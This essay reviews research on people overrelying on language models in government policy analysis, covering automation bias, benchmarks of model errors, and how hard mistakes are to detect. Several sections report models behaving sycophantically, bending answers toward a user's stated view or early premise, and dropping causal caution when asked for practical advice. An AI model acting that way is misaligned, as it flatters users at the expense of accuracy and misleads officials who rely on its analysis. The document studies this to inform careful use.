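# Overreliance on Fallible Language Models in High-Stakes Policy Analysis

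## What overreliance means when the adviser is usually right

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its output when that output is wrong, or giving it a task it cannot do reliably. The problem has reached government because officials and the consultants they hire now use language models to summarise evidence, draft papers and recommend options, and most of the output is correct. A system that is right nine times in ten is worth consulting, so people keep using it and get used to accepting its answers, including the wrong ones. Some of these errors have been found later, including references in official documents to studies that do not exist.

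A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that came next in the original. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the page. When a user types a question, the program computes a likely next fragment, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many current products also search the web or run calculations, which helps, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that every sentence is true. A model can write "A 2019 evaluation found that the scheme raised employment by 4%" even if nobody carried out the evaluation, because sentences of that form are very common.

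Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that models learn statistical patterns in language and do not directly learn causal structure, meaning how intervening on one thing would change another. Policy advice consists largely of causal claims, so it falls to the user to judge whether they hold.

### Policy analysis and its stakes

When a ministry considers free bus travel for people under 25, its analysts first frame the problem by deciding whether the aim is to get young people into work, cut traffic or ease household budgets. They then gather evidence from places that have tried something similar and estimate how many extra journeys the scheme would cause, how many jobs would follow and how much it would cost. They compare the scheme with other options, including doing nothing, and draft the paper that the minister reads. A mistake in one step affects the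 steps after it. If the framing leaves out household budgets, for example, careful estimates won't correct the omission.

A language model can contribute at every stage, but its errors are easier to establish at some stages than at others. A librarian can find out in minutes whether a cited evaluation exists. An estimate of extra jobs may stay untested for years, and there is no answer key to check a framing against.

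A decision counts as high-stakes here when it affects many people, feedback arrives slowly and reversal is expensive. Slow feedback especially weakens the habit of checking. A weather forecaster learns the next morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, but the ministry may wait three years for figures on youth employment, and even then it cannot observe what would have happened without the free buses. By then its analysts will have accepted hundreds of other outputs with no sign of error. And once families have planned around the scheme and bus companies have bought vehicles for it, withdrawing it costs far more than never starting it.

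### Trust, reliance and the two-by-two table

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. It treats trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of somebody or something, and reliance as an action. The two often occur together, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A survey of attitudes would therefore miss the reliance of an official who doubts a model's summary but pastes it into a briefing anyway to meet a deadline.

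Since reliance is an action, an observer can count it. Each output is right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Model wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. When the model is usually right, there are fewer wrong outputs than right ones, so each wrong output accepted raises the overreliance rate by more than each right output rejected raises the underreliance rate.

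Suppose a model gives an analyst 100 answers, 90 of them right, and she accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. If her office counts only the right answers she used, she scores 88%. If it also credits her for rejecting two wrong answers, she scores 90%. She would pass an appraisal with either score. But her overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers she accepted, is 80%, while her underreliance rate, the share of right answers she rejected, is about 2%.

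Her review also achieved very little, reducing the share of wrong answers in her paper from 10% to a little over 8% (8 of the 96 she accepted). If no later reviewer catches those eight, they become surviving errors, mistakes by the model that remain in the work after all human review.

The arithmetic explains why the overall score hides this. Let *r* be the share of answers that are right, *u* the underreliance rate and *o* the overreliance rate. Then

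share of sound decisions = *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*).

When *r* is 0.9, the overreliance rate carries a weight of one tenth, so the whole distance between catching every error and catching none is worth ten points. A small amount of excess caution can cancel it. Compare the analyst with two imaginary colleagues who receive the same 100 answers:

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Sound decisions (of 100) | Overreliance rate |
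|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 88 | 8 | 90 | 80% |
| A colleague who accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| A colleague who rejects whatever she cannot verify | 80 | 0 | 90 | 0% |

All three make 90 sound decisions. If the office counts only the right answers each colleague uses, the one who never checks anything ranks first.

These scores treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in high-stakes decisions they rarely are. Rejecting a right answer usually leads to some hours of repeated work. Accepting a wrong one may put a false estimate in front of a minister. If accepting a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as rejecting a right one, the analyst's mistakes add up to 162 units of harm, those of the colleague who accepts everything to 200, and those of the sceptical colleague to 10. Twenty is only an illustration. An office would have to choose its own figure, and would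 need to know the two error rates separately to use it.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that counting acceptances lumps together people who followed the model and people who had already reached the same answer on their own. Some researchers therefore ask for the user's answer first, show the model's, and count how often the user switches. For numerical estimates, they can use the "weight of advice", which is how far the user moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's. If an analyst first estimates the cost of the bus scheme at £40 million, sees the model's estimate of £80 million and settles on £70 million, she has moved £30 million out of a possible £40 million, a weight of 0.75. Whether she relied too much on the model depends on the true cost, which in policy work may still be unknown.

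### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the chatbot

Psychologists were studying overreliance on automation decades before chatbots could give policy advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people use automation. They called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Its opposite, "disuse", is underreliance. Much of this misuse stems from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over contrary evidence or one's own checking.

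Overreliance produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst copies a false employment figure into a cost estimate. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not mention it. If a model's summary of the bus scheme leaves out rural areas that have no buses, and the analyst's paper leaves them out too, the analyst has accepted nothing false. This makes omissions awkward to place in the two-by-two table, and a reviewer checking the draft sentence by sentence will find no sentence to object to.

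In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in a simplified flight task. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

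The group with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the group without it. But on the six unannounced events, its members missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 in the other group. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none. Overall, the group with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the rest. Based on the total score, an employer would be right to buy the aid.

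The participants also underestimated the aid. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions, but they put each figure at about 81 or 82%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, despite having accurate gauges in front of them and a warning that the aid could fail. They were students doing a demanding laboratory task, so the rates are weak evidence about professionals at a desk, but the experiment shows that people can rely on an aid much more than their trust in it would suggest.

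Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), connected automation bias with complacency, a drop in attention that occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's time. Both affected experts as well as novices. The review concluded that practice did not cure complacency, that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that the bias affected teams as well as individuals. It covered the automation and decision aids of its time, so its negative conclusions about training are a starting point for work on language models but cannot settle whether training would reduce overreliance on them.

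The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers simulated the AI, the study measures how doctors respond to advice they attribute to a machine, not how often a working product would mislead them.

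The same concern now appears in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias much as the aviation researchers did and describe evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They give most space to a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues add that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Their examples come from annotation, medicine and chatbot-assisted writing, so it is reasonable to expect the bias in a policy office too, but they don't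 show how often it would occur there.

### What language models add

The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always accurate. A policy analyst usually has no source that reliable, and the model's output is harder to check than a cockpit alarm.

An alarm covers one subject, so an operator can learn how reliable it is, but a language model answers questions about pension law, epidemiology and port capacity in the same assured prose. Okumura observes that users who have no way of their own to check claims in a field can do little to judge advice in it. People are also poor at predicting how a model will do in one field from its successes in another, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. A transport analyst who has verified a dozen good answers in her own field has learned little about the model's reliability on labour markets, where she would be less able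 to spot a mistake.

The tone would do less harm if it varied with the chance of being right. An adviser is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Language models are often not well calibrated, and readers compound the problem by taking unhedged statements as confident ones. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias worse than it was with alarms and gauges, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. There is better evidence that the bias occurs with language models at all, including a randomised trial with physicians cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

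The two-by-two table also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, but a four-page briefing can be partly right. It may contain forty claims of which thirty-eight are correct, or it may have every fact right but a gap in the logic that connects them. Somebody could apply the table claim by claim, but that takes far longer than reading the briefing. The user doesn't make a single decision to accept the output, either. She asks, reads, asks again and edits. She may reject the model's recommendation but keep its list of options. The model has then shaped her decision through its framing, even though a tally of accepted recommendations will count its advice as rejected.

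Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or with the framing of the question. Bengio and colleagues describe it as producing answers that reflect the user's stated preferences but are less accurate as a result. The ratings used in training may be part of the cause, since people tend to score answers that match their expectations higher than accurate ones that do not. An analyst who asks a model for the case that free buses will raise employment is likely to get one, and she counts her own opinion twice if she then treats that case as independent support for her view.

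The effect may extend to models' caution. Okumura gave four current models correlations that were too weak to justify a causal claim. The models declined to make a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same figures. Okumura attributes the difference to a tendency to be helpful, but infers this from the pattern of answers and did not test the training directly. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI tools, but officials normally ask for practical advice when they put a question.

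## Where language models go wrong in policy analysis

If the analysts working on free bus travel use a language model throughout, their paper could go wrong in at least five ways. The model may cite an evaluation that nobody carried out. It may predict that the scheme will raise youth employment when the scheme would lower it. It may find the scheme good value because the analyst asked for the case in its favour. It may conclude that cheap buses create jobs just because towns with cheap buses have more young people in work. Or it may leave out the cost of hiring more drivers. Researchers have measured most of these errors, some of them well, but they know little about how often models leave things out.

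### Invented and misattributed facts

Members of the public already ask language models factual questions about policy. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of an assistant built for the UK government's website, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general-purpose models answer such questions. The researchers used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the same website. The Open Data Institute, the London research organisation behind the project, stressed the 22,000 queries in its announcement, but no model answered all of them. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered 500.

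A judging model split each answer into claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with the share of expected facts that the model covers, and a perfect answer scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but quality was very uneven. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. The models rarely declined to answer, with the highest rate at 1.4%.

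Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B's answer to such a person wrongly limited the benefit to guardians of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for a parent to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which would send people to court for no reason.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* opens by calling the models "unable to provide reliable information" about key services. The Open Data Institute itself called them "generally accurate", with some answers "significantly wrong", which fits the scores better. But the scores are probably too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.87 even though its answers contained, on average, about 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. That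 is hard to explain unless the small judging model matched several claims to the same fact or approved claims that the expected answer did not contain. The Open Data Institute also announced that models became less accurate when researchers gave them sample answers to imitate, but in the paper's own results, scores fell for six models and rose for five, and the average barely changed.

Language models make more factual errors on questions about legislation and regulation. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US federal policies. The models answered between 42% and 62% of the recall questions correctly. About nine in ten of these questions concerned dates, figures or article numbers, and all were multiple-choice or true/false, so some of the right answers were lucky guesses. When asked to name a state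 that had previously adopted a healthcare policy, one model chose New Mexico when the answer was California. Newer models may well do better, and an analyst can look up such facts, but only if she realises she needs to.

Language models can make factual errors in otherwise competent documents. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the explanatory memorandum that officially justifies each one. Each model wrote every memorandum five times, producing 450 texts, and a judging model scored them against the real memoranda from 1 to 5. The three best models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5, averaged above 4.6 for overall closeness. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments and only 4.09 for getting the facts right. It made the right kinds of argument but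 included invented article numbers and wrong dates.

The models came closest to the official text on proposals that implemented European Union directives or amended procedures, with an average of 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution (3.93), where they replaced the sponsors' reasons with plausible general ones. A legislator who relied on such a memorandum would credit the sponsors with arguments they never made.

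The judging model never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer texts higher. The three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so length may explain part of their lead. An official memorandum is written to defend a bill, so a text can match it closely and still be poor analysis.

### Effects in the wrong direction

A policy can have the opposite effect to the one its designers intended. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether language models correctly identify the direction of a policy's effect, using 40 policies whose effects researchers had already published, including a minimum wage rise in New Jersey, a gun buyback in Australia and a health insurance reform in Colombia. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered a question about each policy under five prompts, ten times per prompt, for a total of 8,000 trials.

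The models were right in 79.6% of trials. For 14 of the policies, they answered a yes/no question about whether a stated effect had occurred, and they scored 98.7%. For the other 26, they chose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", and they scored 69.3%. The lower figure is more informative because the correct answer to all 14 yes/no questions is "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100% on them.

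One of the harder questions concerns a group of Israeli daycare centres that introduced fines in 1998 for parents who collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini found that lateness increased. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to come on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could pay for. The question He put to the models is what would have happened to lateness if the centres had not introduced the fines, and the expected answer is "decrease". To answer correctly, a model has to link fines with more lateness, although penalties usually deter, and then reverse the direction because the question removes the fines. The models were right 39% of the time, even though the study is famous. Across the benchmark, accuracy had no clear relation to a study's citation count.

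He concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when it conflicts with intuition. The wording of the question allows a simpler explanation. A model that reproduces the published finding but overlooks the word "not" will answer "increase", as will a model that assumes fines deter, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish the two errors. "No significant change" is also defensible, since lateness might have stayed the same without the fines.

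Results on the obvious cases, where the published effect is what most people would expect, also suggest that the wording was a problem. With a plain prompt, the models got more than a quarter of the obvious directional questions wrong, and a misleading intuition cannot account for that. Most of these errors disappeared when the prompt told the models to work through the problem in steps:

| Prompt | All 26 directional cases | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
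|---|---|---|
| Asks for causal channels, confounding factors, then a prediction | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Tells the model it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Mentions analysts who say the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Averaged over all five prompts, the counter-intuitive cases were no harder than the obvious ones (69% against 68.2%), which undercuts the paper's main claim. With step-by-step reasoning, however, accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases was 83.8%, and the figures in the table imply about 97% on the other 18. Intuition may therefore account for much of the error that remains with step-by-step reasoning. But this rests on eight cases and on one person's judgement of what counts as counter-intuitive. Three annotators checked that classification and reached only fair agreement,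 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also tried to predict the results and got 25 or 26 of the 40 right, fewer than the models did on average.

The differences between models were at least as large. GPT-5.2 was right in 96.3% of all trials and 94.5% of the counter-intuitive directional ones. GPT-4.1 was right in 43.2% of those counter-intuitive trials, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. He ran the tests in May 2026 and developers have released more capable models since, so 69.3% is a poor estimate of how often current systems get the direction right. The best of them probably make few mistakes on this benchmark. But an office can't assume that a newer model is safer, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the other three and finished third, behind the smaller and older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

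Ministry officials mostly need predictions about policies that nobody has evaluated yet. A high score would also not show that the models can make such predictions, because he chose studies prominent enough that they probably appeared in the models' training data.

Asking the same question several times did little to remove the errors. When He took the most common of each model's ten answers, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 80.5%. If every run had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of ten would be right about 98% of the time. But the errors were correlated, and a model that got a case wrong usually got it wrong in the same way each time. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

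*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) gives US agencies the common advice to put a question to a model more than once, because variation reveals uncertainty and agreement gives greater confidence. An official who gets two different answers does learn that she needs to look further, but if she gets the same answer ten times, she has learned much less than she might think.

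### Answers that follow the question

The worst results in He's benchmark came from a prompt that said some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference and asked whether the model agreed. The analysts' view was wrong in all 26 directional cases, so a model that always deferred to them would have scored zero on those cases. Accuracy there fell from 72% with the plain prompt to 34.2%.

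An official could easily create the same conditions by accident. She might write that most experts doubt a job-training scheme had any effect, and then ask the model what would have happened without it.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The prompt contained two questions, whether the model agreed and whether the outcome would have been essentially the same, but required one of three words that answer neither directly. Some of the errors may come from this confusing format. He also tested only a false claim of no effect, although a minister's office is more likely to supply a false claim of success.

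Giving the model an expert role, a popular technique, also made it less accurate than asking the question plainly. Accuracy fell to 53.3% when the prompt told the model that it was an experienced econometrician. About two thirds of the errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change", which He attributes to excessive hedging.

In a long conversation, a model can bend toward the user's views gradually. Ascher, a lawyer at the organisation Governing for Impact, describes "contextual drift", in which later answers treat a premise the user introduced early on as established. If the bus analyst remarks at the start that the scheme will pay for itself within five years, the model may draft a financing section an hour later that assumes it will. But Ascher also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with standing instructions to be candid, generally declined to write legal arguments that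 were objectively wrong. These are a practitioner's observations, without measured rates.

### Causal claims stronger than the evidence

Often the available figures cannot show whether a policy has any effect, and a model should say so. Okumura's experiment tested this with six scenarios and found that models mostly dropped their caution when the prompt asked for practical advice. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average. Large companies and those in certain industries may be more likely to adopt AI and also have lower costs for other reasons, so the figure does not show that AI lowered their costs. A ministry has the same problem when it compares towns that subsidise buses with towns that do not.

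Four models answered each scenario ten times under an academic prompt and ten times under a practical one, giving 480 answers. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3, and those scoring at least 2 counted as cautious. To score 2, an answer had to name a specific alternative explanation, such as a third factor affecting both figures. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1.

In five of the scenarios, the practical prompt asked for help with a proposal, a plan or an explanation for management, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious. In the sixth, the user asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and only one scenario asked how to judge, so the difference needs a proper test. In the meantime, an official can easily ask how she should judge the evidence before she asks for a recommendation.

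All four models were recent, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were newer than any model in He's test. Greater ability had evidently not removed this error. The models could produce the caution when asked. When Okumura followed each practical answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," the share of cautious answers rose to 73.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT 5.5.

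Based on this, Okumura proposes that organisations use one AI agent to draft the recommendation and a separate agent to audit its causal claims. Okumura did not build or test such a system in the study.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the follow-up sentence helps models distinguish strong evidence from weak or only makes them hedge. In all six scenarios the evidence was too weak to support a causal claim, so a prompt that made models reject every causal claim, including one backed by a well-run randomised trial, would also have scored 100%. An audit agent using such a prompt would object to every paper, and officials would soon stop reading its objections. The follow-up sentence needs to be tested on strong evidence too. It would also help to compare it with a neutral request to think again, which Okumura did not include.

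The scoring is reasonably reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but Okumura scored 50 of its practical answers without seeing the scores it had given, and agreed with 90% of them. All the prompts were in Japanese and none concerned public policy, so the rates could differ for officials' questions.

### Missing options and costs

A model can also give advice that is wrong only because of what it leaves out. The Open Data Institute reports that Qwen3-32B advised a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without first requesting the charity's legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a model recommended immediately dismissing a volunteer for breaking the rules, although the policy required several disciplinary steps first.

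In rulemaking, an omission can undo months of work. US agencies must respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule, of which there may be thousands. As Ascher points out, a court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond adequately. A model that misses an important objection when summarising the comments exposes the agency to that risk.

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring what models omit. In the test by He, models choose from a short list of answers, so they have nothing to omit. Majithia and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the number of supported claims with the number of expected facts, so ten accurate claims about a deadline can offset the omission of an eligibility rule. Lucau and Voicu do score how many official arguments each model covers, and the best model averaged 4.64 out of 5. But those arguments come from a memorandum by the bill's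 sponsors, who have little reason to list its costs or the alternatives to it, so a model could cover every argument and still omit both.

To count omissions, researchers also need a complete list of what the answer should contain. No such list exists for the options open to a government, so nobody yet knows how often a model's policy advice leaves out something that would have changed the decision.

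### Simulated citizens as evidence

Some researchers want language models to stand in for the public. A developer describes many imaginary people, and a model predicts what each would do under a policy. A ministry could test free buses on 10,000 simulated young people in an afternoon and report how many found work.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that simulation results should not inform consequential decisions unless strict conditions hold. One reason is that nobody can observe the effects of a policy that a government did not adopt, so there is often no outcome to compare the simulation with. They do see good uses for simulations, such as finding weak points in an evacuation plan before a large event.

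Conventional forecasts have this problem too, but economists usually state their models' assumptions about behaviour, so critics can dispute them one by one. Simulated citizens' behaviour comes from a language model's training, which makes it much harder to find the assumption that produced a result. A large sample can also mislead. If ten runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake, 10,000 citizens generated by one model may too.

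Language models may also rely on stereotypes when they simulate people. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that the models tend to stereotype parts of the population, and argue that more data would not solve the problem for groups that governments have treated unfairly. Suppose immigrant families rarely claimed a benefit because officials discouraged them. A simulation that predicted low demand would look accurate because it matched the historical records.

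People can then trust such a prediction more than they should. Once it is in the official record, later analysts may use it as a baseline for their own models, even if the original team called it provisional. A political choice about who gains and who loses starts to look like a technical finding. Legislators and residents who cannot examine the simulation have to defer to those who can. Simulations can also be deliberately misused. One that models how immigrants respond to support services could also help a hostile government plan deportations.

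Luo and colleagues therefore want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. They want developers to check results against what those people report about their own lives, and someone other than the commissioning body to do the validation. They also want a record of who made each choice and a formal way for those affected to contest the result. They argue that a government would often have no way to find out how inaccurate simulated citizens are, but their position paper contains no experiments and does not measure that inaccuracy.

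### Where models do well

Models are much better at applying a rule than at remembering one. In the test by Bao and colleagues, scores on applied questions ran from 66% to 80%, well above those for recall. Many models exceeded 75% when they had to calculate something from the figures in a policy or choose the right action in a described situation. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do better on applied questions because the later stages of training concentrate on reasoning. The scoring may also have raised the results, since other language models marked the open-ended answers and could award partial credit. One model, for example, still could not work out how much revenue from land sales had to go to rural areas, although it had all the necessary information. Four human experts with the policy texts in front of them scored 90.1% on the applied questions.

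Models also do well with familiar material, as the Romanian memoranda on European directives showed. Ascher considers them good, and often excellent, at explaining legal and technical concepts that many people have written about. He also recommends them for reviewing literature, setting out competing views, improving prose and arguing against a proposal.

A model's price is a poor guide to how well it does these things. On the questions about UK public services, Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, averaged 0.85, higher than all four ChatGPT models. But the ChatGPT models answered fewer questions.

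Arguing against a proposal is a particularly good use of a language model because bad answers do little harm. If an analyst asks for ten objections to her draft bus scheme and three are baseless, she loses a few minutes dismissing them. One of the other seven may be that the scheme does nothing for villages without a bus service.

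## Which mistakes a reader can detect

Checking a paragraph that a model has written takes an analyst longer than dismissing a baseless objection, and how much longer depends on the kind of mistake in it. Here is an imaginary paragraph from a briefing on free bus travel for people under 25:

> A 2021 evaluation by Harlow and Pine found that free travel raised youth employment by 4%. In the national travel survey, 38% of unemployed people under 25 named bus fares as their main obstacle to finding work. Past fare cuts of 10% raised journeys by 3%, so abolishing fares would raise them by 30%, or about 50 extra journeys a year for each of the 600,000 people eligible. At £1.40 per extra journey, this would cost £24 million a year. The scheme would bring 5,000 more young people into work within three years.

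Suppose that all five sentences are wrong.

### What each mistake costs to find

The evaluation by Harlow and Pine does not exist. The analyst can discover this by searching a library catalogue for the authors and the year.

The travel survey exists, so looking it up would only reassure her. But the survey's 38% is the share of people who named any transport problem, including having no bus route. Only 9% named fares. To learn this, she has to open the survey, find the table and read the wording of the question. Even people who know the technology well skip this step. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports that a journalist who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented.

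A reader can check the annual cost by recalculating it. If 600,000 people each make 50 extra journeys at £1.40 a journey, the cost is £42 million, and the model swapped the digits to give £24 million. The multiplication takes a minute, but tracing the 600,000 and the £1.40 back to their sources could take an hour.

Checking the 30% rise in journeys requires expert judgement. The arithmetic is correct, and past fare cuts did have the stated effect. The mistake is to assume that a result from small cuts for passengers of all ages still holds when fares for young people fall to zero. A generalist would have no reason to question the figure. A transport economist might object to it at once, but the analyst has to find one and wait for a reasoned opinion. Experts may also disagree about the right figure, as they did over a parameter in the 2025 United States tariff formula.

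Readers can't check the claim about 5,000 jobs until the employment figures are published. If the government has introduced free travel everywhere by then, there will be no comparable area without it, and readers may never discover the error.

| Mistake in the paragraph | What it takes to find it | Rough checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evaluation | A lookup | 5 minutes |
| Misreported survey | A reading of the source | 30 minutes |
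| Wrong annual cost | A recalculation | 1 minute for the sum, an hour for its inputs |
| Unsuitable fare assumption | Expert judgement | Several days |
| Wrong jobs forecast | The outcome, plus a comparison | Three years, or never |

These times are guesses, but even the low ones add up. Checking a briefing with forty claims takes about 23 hours if each claim needs a lookup and a reading. The analyst probably used the model to save time, but Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours saved.

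She is therefore likely to do the easy checks and skip the hard ones, but she learns little from the easy checks about the rest of the paragraph. She could delete the invented evaluation, correct the cost to £42 million and feel that she had reviewed the paragraph properly, even though the new cost still rested on the doubtful 30%.

Omissions are harder to find than any of these mistakes. Suppose unemployed people under 25 already travel at half price, so free travel would change less for them than the paragraph implies. The checks in the table wouldn't reveal this, because each starts from a sentence on the page and none of the sentences points to the discount. The analyst would have to know about the discount already or have a list of what a briefing on fares should cover. Estimating the checking time makes little sense, because a search for omissions has no natural end.

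A reader with her own record of the facts is better able to notice what a model's draft leaves out. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-generated clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. The medical students in the study used the AI drafts to revise notes they had already written, and the quality of their notes generally did not decline. A minister who sees only the model's draft has nothing to compare it with.

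### Confident wording and other cues

The analyst cannot check everything, so she has to decide which sentences to doubt, and one obvious cue is how sure the model sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how reliable that cue is. They gave three models about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include an expression of confidence in every answer. They sorted these expressions from weak ("I think") to strong ("I am 100% sure it is").

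GPT-4o, the best of the three models, was wrong 15% of the time on average when it used strong wording, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The averages for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was at least slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so their tone would not have helped a reader detect mistakes.

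Rathi and colleagues recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the model 65% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

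Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to get an "overreliance risk":

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on.

For GPT-4o in English, the risk is 11.26% × 66.34%, or about 7.5%. Out of 100 strongly worded answers, people would rely on seven or eight wrong ones. In Japanese, the risk was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B.

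This differs from the overreliance rate, which covers only wrong answers. The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, so the overreliance rate for strongly worded English answers would be 66%. This assumption had to hold in the experiment, because participants saw only the opening words, not the answer itself. Readers who see the whole answer and know something about the subject may rely on wrong answers less often. The two rates also come from different sets of questions, and the models are now old. The product is useful for comparing languages and models, but it can't predict how often a current model would mislead an official.

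More hedging would not necessarily help. In Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak. Yet participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English answers of the same strength, which suggests that people discount hedges they see all the time. Models also rarely indicate their confidence unless prompted to. People rely on plain statements such as "The answer is" even more than on emphatic ones, and most sentences in a briefing are plain statements.

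Ibrahim and colleagues list other features that make a model's text look expert, including citations and a structured layout. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that a model's explanations did little to help people judge whether its answers were right. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers, most with explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it had computed for its answer, which users do not normally see.

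The models' internal confidence was much closer to their actual accuracy than people's estimates were. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

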